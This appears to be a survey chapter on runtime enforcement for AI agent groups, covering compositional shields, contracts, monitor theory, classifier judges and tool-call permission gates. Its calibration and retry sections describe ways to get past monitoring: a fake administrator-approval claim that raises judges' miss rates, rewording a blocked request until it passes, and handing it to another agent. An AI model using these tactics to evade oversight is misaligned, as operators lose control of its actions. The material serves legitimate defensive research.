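In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) give each agent its own shield instead of using a central one. Each agent observes some of the system's variables, and a program computes that agent's shield from a small model containing only those variables.

Leaving out variables can hide a danger, as Brorholt and colleagues show with their own version of the (1,1) case. Two agents start at (0,0), and each can raise its own number to 1 but cannot see the other's. Suppose the program treats an observation as safe if at least one matching state of the whole system is safe. Agent 1 may raise its number because (1,0) is safe, and agent 2 may do the same because (0,1) is safe. Together they reach (1,1), which is unsafe. The program must therefore treat an observation as safe only if every matching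 state is safe.

In their first theorem, Brorholt and colleagues prove that if every agent has a local shield that meets this stricter test for that agent's safety property, the shields together enforce all the properties. The proof is by contradiction. If the group reached a state that violated some agent's property, that agent would have made an observation that its shield was built to avoid. They acknowledge that the theorem is often useless in practice because such shields may not exist.

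The main example is a line of cars with automatic cruise control. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Once a second it brakes, coasts or accelerates. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. The front car drives unpredictably, and no shield controls it. Two cars that touch are damaged and come to a standstill.

The obvious property for each car is to keep a safe gap to the car in front. But no local shield can guarantee this for any car except the last in line, because the car behind might hit it, and a damaged car cannot control its gap. Drivers normally trust the driver behind to brake. Brorholt and colleagues let each shield make a similar assumption, that the car behind will never cause a crash. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it won't cause a crash without relying on another car. The second-last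 car's shield relies on that guarantee, and so on up the line.

In general, the designers number the agents and give each one a property φᵢ that may rely only on the properties of agents with lower numbers:

for each i: if φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ hold, shield i guarantees φᵢ.

By the second theorem, the shields together then enforce all n properties, provided that they always leave the group at least one joint action. Shield 1 relies on no assumptions about the other agents, so φ₁ holds whatever they do. The program computed shield 2 to enforce φ₂ in a system that may do anything compatible with φ₁. With shield 1 in place, the real system does only some of those things, and removing possible behaviour cannot create a new violation, so φ₂ also holds. The same argument applies to every later agent.

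While running, each agent needs only its own observations and sends no messages. Someone has to find suitable promises before the agents run. Brorholt and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and call finding them "an art".

### How much time the ordered method saves

Brorholt and colleagues first tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of which it would control. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. To make a comparison possible, they reduced the largest permitted gap from 200 to 50 metres. The central shield then took 78 minutes to compute, and the local shields took 3 seconds.

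Computing one local shield for the full range of gaps took 6.5 seconds. The problem is the same for every controlled car, so the researchers reused this shield for all nine of them in a line of ten cars.

The shielded cars then learned to follow each other closely. Each run's score was the sum of the gaps between cars over 100 seconds, so lower was better. The shields made training easier because a car no longer had to learn how to cope with crashes from behind, and the cars could learn one after another. Their best score was 26,435, and they never broke the safety rule in evaluation. MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training several agents together, reached 16,854 in its best run without a shield, but its cars drove very close together at the risk of a crash. The two groups used different learning algorithms, so the difference in scores does not isolate the effect of the shields.

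In the second case study, ten chemical production units pass material to each other and finally to two consumers. Each unit has a storage tank and observes only its own tank's level and a shared timer. It can open or close its inflows, but it cannot stop other units from drawing material out. No tank may overflow, and the tanks of units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty.

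Unit 9 cannot guarantee on its own that it will never run empty, because its one outside supplier delivers less than the consumer may demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit to guarantee that it never runs empty. The guarantees for units 1 to 3 don't depend on other units, those for units 4 and 5 depend on units 1 to 3, and so on through the network. Computing these local shields took less than a second, while computing a central shield was infeasible. The lowest cost of buying material was 172 with local shields and units trained one at a time, 292 with a shielded policy that controlled all units together, and 291 with unshielded MAPPO.

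The promises in the plant are stricter than the original rule, which allowed units 1 to 8 to run empty. The group gives up some safe behaviour, though less than in the bridge example, so that each unit can have a simple, separate shield.

### Promises that rely on each other

The ordered method needs a first agent that relies on nobody. If the line of cars closes into a ring, as on a crowded roundabout, every car has another behind it. Every promise then relies on another, so the proof has no starting point.

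It would be a mistake to let every agent simply assume that the others keep their promises. "If agent 1 keeps its promise, so does agent 2" and "if agent 2 keeps its promise, so does agent 1" are both true when neither agent keeps its promise, so together they don't prove that either one does.

Adalat and colleagues instead check all the promises together. Their assume-guarantee contract is a list of safety properties φ₁, …, φₙ, one per agent, each of which may rely on all the others. A program certifies the contract if it passes two tests. The promises must together imply the group's safety property Φ:

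φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₙ imply Φ.

The agents must also be able to keep all the promises from the start using separate sets of permitted actions. To test this, the program removes losing states in rounds, as it would for a central shield. It starts with the states in which no promise is broken, and each round keeps

Wₖ₊₁ is the set of all states in Wₖ for which there are non-empty action sets M₁, …, Mₙ, one for each agent, such that every joint action in M₁ × … × Mₙ leads only to states in Wₖ.

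When a round removes nothing, the program has reached a fixed point. The contract passes if the initial state is still in the set. Each agent's local shield then allows the actions in its own set Mᵢ.

The soundness theorem states that if the group starts in this set and every agent always chooses an action that its shield allows, then every promise holds forever, and therefore so does Φ. This is because, as with a central shield, any allowed joint action keeps the group in the set for one more step. On the roundabout, each car relies on the car behind having kept its promise so far, and the action sets ensure that all the promises also hold at the next step. This mutual reliance is harmless because no promise can be the first to fail.

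Requiring separate action sets does not by itself make more states losing, because if a safe joint action exists, the program can give each agent only its part of that action. But the right part may depend on things the agent cannot see. Adalat and colleagues therefore require that each agent can work out its own action set from the active contract and its past observations, without knowing the other agents' sets.

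The states in this calculation describe the whole group, so their number grows as fast as it does for a central shield. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this growth by solving a small problem for each agent. Adalat and colleagues can handle mutual promises but need a central computation before deployment.

### Choosing a contract and testing it

A safe contract can still be a poor choice. In the bridge example, "both agents always play 0" would pass both tests. Adalat and colleagues use a program to generate many candidate contracts and keep the certified ones. During training, the agents use one contract for several episodes, measure the team's reward, and then try another, gradually favouring those that produce the highest rewards. The researchers prove that safety holds throughout if the agents change contracts only between episodes. They also prove that the best safe policy remains available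 if at least one certified contract allows it, but not that the selection process will find that contract.

Tests of the method covered six simulated environments and 15 learning algorithms and variants, some shielded and some not. In three of the environments, no independent shields could enforce the chosen safety property.

| Environment | Safety property | Independent shields exist? | Contracts checked | Contracts certified |
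|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | every follower keeps a safe gap | yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland (trains) | no train becomes deadlocked | yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | no agent tries and fails to collect food | yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Connector (routes on a grid) | reserved routes stay clear | no | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | empty robots do not block robots with requested shelves | no | 1,369 | 16 |
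| Pressure Plate | the runner always has a way back | no | 2 | 1 |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through them to a goal. The runner must have a way back until it reaches the goal. A shield that assumes nothing about the other agents has to keep the runner away from the doors, because one of them might step off its plate and trap the runner. When the other two agents guarantee that they will stay on their plates, the shield can let the runner through.

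A different problem arises in Connector, where one agent can block another's reserved route by standing on it. The agent with the reserved route cannot force the other agent off, so its own shield cannot keep the route clear. The other agent has to promise to stay off the route.

Where independent shields existed, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and came close to the results of a shielded learner that controlled all agents centrally. These results come from three runs per setting, and the standard set-ups had only two or three controlled agents. Training took about as long with contracts as with independent shields, but this comparison leaves out the time spent building the library of contracts. The experiments support the claim that contracts recover useful behaviour, but they provide little evidence about larger groups.

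### When one agent has no shield

All three methods allow any policy, including a hostile one, as long as every agent has a working shield. Such a shield removes the actions that would break its agent's promise, so a broken promise means that a shield is missing, faulty or bypassed. This can easily happen in an open group, where a newcomer may arrive without a shield.

In the bridge example, suppose the contract is that agent 2 always plays 0, but agent 2 has no shield and plays 1. Agent 1's shield still allows agent 1 to play 1, so the group can reach (1,1) even though that shield works as designed. The shield can't react to agent 2's move because both agents choose at the same time.

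| Shields | Both in place | Only agent 1's in place | Only agent 2's in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises: both may play only 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| Agent 2 promises 0, agent 1 may play 0 or 1 | safe | (1,1) possible | safe |

The shields without promises never let anyone cross the bridge, but here either one alone prevents (1,1). With the contract, the group can cross, but its safety depends entirely on agent 2's shield. An operator who cannot be sure that every agent has a shield may therefore have reason to choose the shields without promises, despite the restriction.

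The ordered method limits the damage from a missing shield because each promise relies only on agents with lower numbers. If car 5's shield is missing, the proofs for cars 1 to 4 still hold, but the proofs from car 5 onwards fail. For example, if car 5 hits car 6, car 6 can no longer keep its promise to car 7. With mutual promises, one missing shield means the theorem no longer applies to the group at all, although the group may still be safe, as it is in the table when only agent 1's shield is missing.

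Agents can also fail by following different contracts. Suppose agent 1's shield uses the contract in which agent 2 promises to play 0, while agent 2's shield uses the one in which agent 1 promises to play 0. Each contract is safe and each shield enforces its part correctly, but both agents may still play 1. Adalat and colleagues therefore have the agents agree on the active contract before an episode begins, which requires some communication then but none during the episode.

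### Can shielded agents influence unshielded ones?

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied groups in which only some agents have shields. Their framework, SMARL, uses a softer kind of shield that makes risky actions less likely instead of always blocking them. If π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, the shield changes it to

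π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe given a) / P(safe).

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. The first is always safe and the second is safe 20% of the time, so the agent's overall chance of acting safely is 60%. The shield raises the probability of choosing the first action to about 83% and lowers that of the second to about 17%, which brings the overall chance to about 87%.

Chatterji and Acar prove that each shielded agent is, in expectation, at least as safe as it would be without its shield. An agent can still take an unsafe action at any step, unless its shield gives that action zero probability of being safe. They also use "safe" broadly, to include following a norm such as cooperating. Their result is therefore much weaker than a guarantee that the group never enters a forbidden state.

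In one experiment, five agents played a public goods game. Each agent either keeps its money or pays it into a pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally among all five. The researchers varied the number of agents, from zero to five, that had a shield forcing them to always pay. The group cooperated more as more agents had shields. Part of this increase is automatic, since three shielded agents out of five guarantee at least 60% cooperation whatever the other two do.

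Agents that shared more of their neural networks generally cooperated more, even in a version of the game where paying into the pot loses money. Training the shielded agents had changed the shared network, which the unshielded agents also used.

In a second experiment, five agents on a grid could harvest plants alone or hunt stags together for a larger reward. An agent that hunted a stag alone received a penalty. The agents caught more stags as more of them were shielded. When the agents shared their whole network, shielding two of the five was enough to produce clearly more cooperation than in the other set-ups. These agents also received the most penalties for hunting alone.

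The influence on unshielded agents comes from training and does not enforce safe behaviour. Agents from different companies would not normally share a network, and a hostile agent would have no reason to copy its neighbours. In the bridge example, an unshielded agent 2 could still play 1.

The stag experiments also support Adalat and colleagues' view that a stricter shield can help a team. With two agents, unshielded learners caught an average of 0.09 stags. A weak shield, which required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, raised this to 12.8, and a stronger one to 77.3. The stronger shield left the agents fewer choices, but those choices made it easier to coordinate.

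### Contracts for language-model reasoning

*VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) applies contracts to groups of language-model agents that work on a question together. An action in this system is a reasoning step, such as deriving a claim from earlier ones. A program extracts each step from the agent's text and checks it against formal rules, for example that no step may contradict an established fact. If a step fails, the shield generates alternatives, discards those that break a rule, and picks the one that best fits the original step and the known facts. If none passes, the agent abstains.

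Each agent j has an assumption Aⱼ, that the messages it receives meet certain conditions, and a guarantee Gⱼ, that its own steps obey its rules. The designers have to establish three things:

1. For each agent, Aⱼ implies Gⱼ.
2. All the guarantees together imply all the assumptions.
3. All the guarantees together imply that the group's reasoning is consistent.

The first two conditions depend on each other, as the promises on the roundabout do. Zhang and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by having the agents work in lock-step rounds. If all messages in one round meet the conditions, every agent's next step obeys its rules, so the messages in the next round meet the conditions too. Their guarantee excludes groups whose agents work at different speeds and send messages whenever they finish, because the proof goes round by round and those agents share no rounds.

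They tested panels of four agents on questions in mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The full system had a logical inconsistency rate of 0%, compared with 7.8% for a system that used only shields and 31.7% for majority voting. Its accuracy was 95.0% in mathematics, 85.4% in medicine and 90.0% in cybersecurity, higher than any alternative they tested. The size of the cybersecurity gain over the shield-only system is unclear, because it is 3 points in the paper's text and 8 in its table.

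In the mathematics test, removing the shields raised the inconsistency rate from 0% to 14.7% but left accuracy at 95.0%. Both results fit the guarantee, which covers only the written rules and does not ensure that a correct step is among the alternatives.

VACS is less suitable for unverified agents for two reasons. First, the system estimates how much weight each agent gives to values such as rigour, brevity and safety, and the agent's shield includes only the rules for values with enough weight. An agent that gives little weight to safety could therefore get a shield without the safety rule. Second, in stress tests with adversarial cases, the system rejected or replaced only 96.8% of unsafe actions. A shield with complete rules and a reliable checker would have stopped them all. Zhang and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept that is not ready for operational use.

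## Which properties of a group can be enforced at runtime?

Gates and shields can enforce payment caps and collision rules, which are safety properties. Operators may also want every payment to eventually be confirmed, private data to stay private, or competing agents not to collude. Whether an enforcer can guarantee such a rule depends on the rule's form and on what the enforcer can observe and change.

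### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider worked out the limits of a monitor that watches one run of a program and halts it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if each run's compliance depends on that run alone, because the monitor has no access to other runs. Among these rules, it can exactly enforce only safety properties, because the program might stop before later steps correct a violation.

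Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. "No agent waits more than 60 seconds for the database" is a safety property, since a violation is complete as soon as the time runs out. But a monitor that halts agents cannot keep the time from running out. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory to overcome several of its limitations, and Ray credits their work with separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

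Halting monitors are easy to combine. If several watch the same system, together they enforce all their rules, because removing more runs never violates a safety property. Separate teams can therefore write the monitors for payments and file access. Shields that must always leave some action available are harder to combine, so Brorholt and colleagues had to require that their shields together leave the group at least one joint action.

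### Monitors that hold actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can do more than halt a program. A suppression automaton can skip individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both.

An edit automaton is a monitor that can report success to the program while it keeps the action in a queue. It carries out the queued actions once they form an acceptable sequence, and if they never do, it carries out none of them. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

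One example is a market where customers may take apples before paying but must then pay for them. The sequence "take 3" is unacceptable unless "pay 3" follows. A halting monitor would have to either stop honest customers or let thieves go. The edit automaton holds back "take 3" until the next action shows whether the customer pays.

For runs of finite length, edit automata can enforce any property of individual runs that a program can check. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, extended the theory to runs that may never end. They proved that edit automata can enforce renewal properties, provided that a program can check finite runs and that doing nothing is acceptable. P is a renewal property if

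for every infinite run σ: σ is in P exactly when infinitely many finite prefixes of σ are in P.

Under a renewal property, an acceptable run keeps returning to points where everything done so far is acceptable, and the monitor can release the actions it has queued at those points. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything eventually runs an audit".

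In a group, overlapping actions can prevent the run from ever reaching such a point. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and several agents produce this sequence:

pay₁, pay₂, confirm₁, pay₃, confirm₂, pay₄, confirm₃, …

Suppose every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one payment is always open. A monitor that waits until no payment is open would hold the queue forever. Ligatti and colleagues show this with programs that open and close resources, and conclude that an edit automaton can enforce "whatever is opened is eventually closed" only if there is a single resource. If the order of separate payments does not matter, the monitor could instead release each payment together with its own confirmation.

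### Payments that cannot be taken back

Ray uses a simpler version of the payment rule, in which one later confirmation covers all earlier payments. This is a renewal property, so an edit automaton can enforce it by holding payments until a confirmation comes. A gate that must decide on each payment immediately cannot enforce it, as two streams of proposals show.

| Agent proposes | What the gate would have to do with the payment |
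|---|---|
| pay, then confirm | allow it, because the whole stream complies |
| pay, then nothing | block it, because no confirmation will follow |

When the payment arrives, the two streams are still identical, so the gate must treat them the same. If it allows the payment, it may let through one that is never confirmed, and it cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have complied.

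Holding the payment helps only if the supplier can confirm before the money moves. A supplier that confirms only after receiving the money will never confirm a held payment. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their example, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it.

Language-model agents often need the real result of one action, such as a price lookup, before they can choose the next. For such cases, Ligatti and colleagues prove that if the monitor must release each action of a compliant program before the next one arrives, even edit automata can enforce only safety properties, unless something else already limits what the program can do.

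Designers can sometimes change the rule instead. "No payment without an earlier approval" is a safety property because the uncertain event, approval, must come before the irreversible one, payment. But the guarantee is different, since a supplier might approve a payment and never confirm that it arrived.

### What a gate can enforce before actions take effect

Ray makes the limit exact for gates that allow, block or replace an agent's tool calls before they take effect. The paper is a preprint, and its proofs build on older results about monitors. By its first theorem, a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule if and only if

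1. the rule is a safety property, and
2. the gate's memory and tests are enough to recognise every acceptable finite history.

A gate that can only store and compare names cannot enforce a daily payment cap, because that requires counters. Allowing a gate to replace actions does not let it enforce more rules, and a gate that chooses at random can still enforce only safety properties.

The theorem assumes that the gate gets a correct answer to every factual question in the rule. It also assumes that blocking an action has no outside effect, so the gate always has a safe option. This second assumption is reasonable for an email or a payment but not for a moving car.

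Before deploying a rule, its author may want to check it for mistakes, starting with whether it can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every rule if the rule language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a tool that could always answer would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A gate can still apply such a rule one step at a time.

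Ray also describes a more limited language for which the test is always possible. Its counters can only go up, and its rules can compare them only with fixed numbers, not with each other. It can express spending caps, quotas, "log in before access" and "send nothing after the user revokes permission". The analysis is manageable because a counter's exact value no longer matters once it has passed its cap, and because checking whether a cap per recipient can ever be broken requires following only one recipient, however many there are.

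Small changes can take a rule outside this language. Letting a refund restore part of a supplier's daily allowance does so because the counter then has to go down. The rule "No agent may receive ten more jobs than any other" is also outside it, since it compares two counters. Such rules may still be possible to analyse, but Ray's result doesn't guarantee it.

### Properties that compare several runs

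Some rules cannot judge a run by itself, so a halting monitor cannot exactly enforce them. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such rules a general theory. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. If T is the set of all runs that a system can produce, then

T satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P, and

T satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H.

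"The mean response time in each run is below one second" is a trace property, but the same limit on the mean over all runs is a hyperproperty, because a slow run may be acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

Absence of information flow is also a hyperproperty. One definition, noninterference, requires that every possible run have a counterpart without the secret inputs in which everything public is the same. Suppose a hospital agent's secret input is whether a patient has a certain disease, and the agent sends one digit to an outside agent. In the observed run, the patient is ill and the digit is 1. Two systems could have produced this run.

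| System | Digit if ill | Digit if healthy | Leaks the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sends the diagnosis | 1 | 0 | yes |

A monitor cannot distinguish them because the observed run does not show what the agent would have sent for a healthy patient.

Blocking can even create a leak. If a gate stops the agent's daily message only when the patient is ill, the missing message reveals the diagnosis. Clarkson and Schneider give the related example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If someone removes the first two options, the system always reveals the secret. Operators therefore cannot add monitors as freely as they can for safety properties.

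A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter safety property. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow work this way. For example, if the hospital agent may not send anything to outsiders after it reads a patient's file, it cannot leak the diagnosis in a message to them. But the rule also blocks harmless messages.

An operator can make the missing comparison in testing by running the hospital system twice, changing only the diagnosis. A different digit is evidence of a leak, but language models can vary their output at random, so the operator would need many runs to rule out chance. Matching outputs would not prove the system is free of leaks, because other inputs might still reveal one.

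### Which definitions of collusion and fairness can a gate enforce?

The same distinction applies to collusion and fairness, and the answer depends on how someone defines them.

| Rule | What it takes to show a violation | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers never message each other | one message | yes |
| A seller's price does not depend on its rival's private data | runs where the private data differ | only through a stricter rule |
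| Prices are no higher than independent sellers would charge | runs with independent sellers | only through a stricter rule, such as a price cap |
| No agent takes more than ten turns while another waits | one finite run | yes, by blocking the eleventh turn |
| Every waiting agent eventually gets a turn | one endless run | no |
| A loan decision would be the same if the applicant's sex were different | a run with that one change | only through a stricter rule, such as removing the information |
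| Two groups of customers have the same average wait over all runs | all runs | no |

The gate can enforce the rules about messages and turns because they name events it can stop. The rule about independent sellers is closer to what people mean by collusion, but checking it requires comparing the market with a hypothetical one in which the same sellers have no contact. An experiment can run that second market, but a monitor in a live market has no such comparison.

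Replacing "eventually" with a limit can help enforce fairness. If the limit counts turns, the gate can enforce it by blocking other agents, but blocking them would not enforce a limit in seconds. The waiting agent still has to take its turn when it gets the chance.

### When no monitor sees the whole group

Even a safety property is hard to enforce if each monitor sees only part of the group. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states when a partial view is enough. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor sees of a history τ, and b(τ) the correct answer to the question it has to decide. The view is sufficient if, for all possible histories τ and τ′,

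obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

Ferrando proves that an exact monitor can work from this view if and only if the condition holds. In the split-payment example, a gate that monitors only agent 4's payments receives the same input, 3,000, whether the other agents have sent nothing or 9,000. The correct decision differs between these cases, so no change to the gate's program can make it exact. Like a local shield, it can stay safe only by refusing ambiguous payments, including many harmless ones.

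Designers can often give monitors a better view by choosing where to place them. For the payment cap, one monitor per supplier would be enough, because all payments to that supplier would pass through it. Each monitor would see everything relevant to its own cap without seeing everything the group does.

When a rule depends on facts recorded by different monitors, the monitors have to share those facts as well as their verdicts. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuation flights. The agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the manifest and sends the aircraft across. Each call looks acceptable by itself. Only a monitor that combines the marking, the aircraft's position and the text of the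 manifest can detect the violation. A vote among three separate monitors would miss it because none of them would report a violation.

One agent makes all four calls in this example, but four agents could make one each. When Kekatos and colleagues combined monitors for location, timing and text in simulations, no attack succeeded and they observed no false alarms. Each monitor alone, and each pair, let a substantial share of the attacks through.

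Filtering events can also change what a rule means. Suppose a repair needs an approval among the last six events. If the monitor discards routine events, an older approval may be among the last six it keeps. Ferrando therefore requires designers to check the view again whenever they change the filter.

Monitors also need to treat attempts and completed actions differently. If a monitor records a forbidden attempt as a permanent violation and the gate then blocks everything, a single faulty agent could halt the group. Ferrando suggests a gate that checks each request against the actions that took effect, with failed attempts kept in a separate log.

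Ferrando assumes a central service that delivers all events in one order. Agents on separate machines may not have such a service, in which case their monitors may have to rely on causal order, which records only which events could have influenced which others.

### Rules that only a classifier can judge

Some rules depend on a question that no exact test can answer. "Never email private data to an unapproved address" is a safety property, but enforcing it requires software to classify whether a message contains private data. The classifier is usually a trained model that scores each message, and the gate blocks messages whose score exceeds a threshold. The gate can let a forbidden action through (a miss) or stop a permitted one (a false block).

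Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 100 actions a day, 1% of all actions are forbidden, and the judge misses 1% of those. The expected number of misses per day is

1,000 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10.

An agent that attempts one forbidden action a day has only a 1% chance of getting it past the judge. The whole group attempts 1,000 a day, so if the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it catches them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. To keep the chance of any miss in a day to 5%, the company would need a judge that misses only about 0.005% of forbidden actions, or 1 in 20,000.

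If the judge also blocks 5% of permitted actions, it wrongly blocks 4,950 actions a day and correctly blocks 990, so five out of six blocks are mistakes.

If the errors are not independent, the average is still ten misses, but the misses may cluster. Agents that use the same model may all use a wording that the judge fails to recognise, which could cause hundreds of misses on one day and none for weeks.

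Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but increases misses. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate for a given amount of information. No combination of judges can get below that rate with the same information, though more information may lower it.

Knowing where an instruction came from can help a judge model identify unauthorised tool calls. Ray tested judge models on 123 pairs of identical tool calls with identical instructions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output. A judge given only the call must score 50%, since the calls are the same. With the source included, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 96.7% of pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56.1% of pairs, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model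 in 50%.

### Calibration

To calibrate the threshold, the operator collects known forbidden actions, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. Ray uses conformal risk control, which allows for the limited sample by counting one extra miss. So even if the judge catches all n examples, the method cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds on average, and only if later forbidden actions resemble the examples.

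Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. Only 35 of the instructions were attackers' goals, and half of those were available for each calibration. Even 18 examples without a miss can certify a miss rate no lower than 1/19, or 5.3%. At a target of 5%, the procedure therefore blocked everything for every judge. At a target of 10%, a gate using the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the permitted instructions. The judges saw the instructions without the context of a real tool call, so these results are better evidence of the limits of small samples than of how judges perform in actual use.

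The company with 1,000 agents would need far more examples. To certify a miss rate of 0.005%, it would have to collect about 20,000 forbidden actions and find a threshold that catches all of them.

A hostile agent can also make its actions look different from the examples. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text that the judges read, without changing the instruction. At a fixed threshold, the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Even an increase of 0.1 percentage points would add one expected miss per 1,000 forbidden actions. Calibration therefore does not provide a guarantee for every policy π.

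Sometimes the operator can avoid the judge by using a stricter rule. Enforcing "Send no email to unapproved addresses" requires only a list of approved addresses. This rule prevents every leak that the original rule was meant to stop, but it also blocks harmless messages to any address not on the list.

### Blocking changes what agents propose next

Error rates measured on recorded actions may not predict how a gate performs, because agents react when it blocks them. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate. After a block, one stops making forbidden proposals, while the other may try again. The judge is equally accurate for both, but the second system needs more intervention to stay safe. Logs recorded without a gate don't show this difference, so operators have to test the agents with the gate running.

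In such a test, a gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks on an agent from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but blocked 78% of calls. Ray then compared 389 tasks with and without a gate. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With a more permissive gate that used a 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's behaviour, but random variation between runs could also explain some of them.

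Blocking an action can also lead an agent to a permitted solution. Kekatos and colleagues tested a planner that had no information about the rules. It reached a forbidden state in most simulated missions without a shield and in none with one. Four out of five missions in which the shield blocked an action still ended in an acceptable outcome.

Retries are more dangerous with a fallible judge than with an exact check. If an agent rewords a forbidden request and each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the agent has about an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. A gate can counter this by keeping a record of earlier attempts. In Ray's exact calculations for a two-step model of retries, a gate that used the full history kept the risk at 5% for about half the cost of one with a fixed threshold. In a group, the record has to cover all the agents, because a blocked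 agent may pass the request to another that has no earlier attempts on record.

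## How do permission checks constrain groups of language-model agents?

A permission check determines whether a tool call may run. When an agent works alone, the call itself may contain enough information to decide. In a group, the decision may also depend on which agent requested the call, what that agent had read, and whether anyone approved it. Systems that check tool calls differ mainly in how much of this information they collect, which determines the rules they can enforce.

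### The path of a tool call

To send an email, a language model must write text that names a tool and its inputs, and an ordinary program then runs the tool. Engineers can therefore put a reference monitor between the text and the tool. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that attaches to existing agent software. When an agent proposes an email, FORGE goes through five steps.

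1. It intercepts the call. FORGE wraps the function that starts tools, so the call pauses before the email leaves. It also wraps two common programming libraries for web requests, in case the code inside a tool contacts the internet directly.
2. It gathers facts about the call (the tool, the recipient, the text), about the identity and roles of whoever is acting, and about earlier events that may have influenced the call. It checks identities against login credentials, not against what the agent claims.
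3. It evaluates the policy, a list of rules that the operator fixed in advance.
4. It reaches a verdict. If any rule denies the call, the call does not run, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, the operator's default decides.
5. It sends feedback. A blocked agent receives the reason and often a suggested remedy, and it may try again.

In one demonstration, a coding agent wrote a search function and tried to publish it to a shared code repository. FORGE blocked the command with a message to run a security scan first. The scan found that attackers could use the search box to insert their own database commands. The agent repaired the code, passed the scans and published it. The policy required a passing scan after every edit but had no rule about this particular flaw.

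### What a check can take into account

The simplest checks apply to one call at a time. Palumbo and colleagues place Progent, by Shi and colleagues (2025), in this category. These checks can enforce "no refund above 100 dollars" or "send email only to these addresses", but not "look up an order only after the customer has logged in", because the login is a separate, earlier call.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is any transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The rule allows this transfer but requires the user's approval for one to a new colleague also called Bob. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have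 a language model re-examine the plan. Stopping the agent works whatever the model outputs, but re-examining the plan makes the outcome depend on a model again.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each call against the history of earlier calls and the current contents of the database. In one test, a customer asks to return a camera from a numbered order. The agent may open the order only if it has successfully looked up the customer's identity and the order belongs to that customer. Without the second condition, a logged-in customer could read other people's orders.

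Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still writing it, and makes the model write a different one if the call would break a rule. On a customer-service benchmark, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

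Some rules specify what must happen next. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, point out that a FORGE policy can require an earlier event but not a follow-up. Their system, ContrAgent, can require an agent's next call after some event to use a particular tool, and it rejects any other call. It cannot make the agent act, so if the session ends before the agent makes the required call, ContrAgent can only record the failure.

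ContrAgent was also tested on customer-service tasks in seven domains to see whether protection depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents that had the rules in their prompt correctly refused 94% of forbidden tasks, and agents under ContrAgent refused 98%. With a smaller version of the model, agents with the rules in their prompt refused only 45%, while agents under ContrAgent still refused 98%. The enforcement claim predicts this result because it holds for every policy π.

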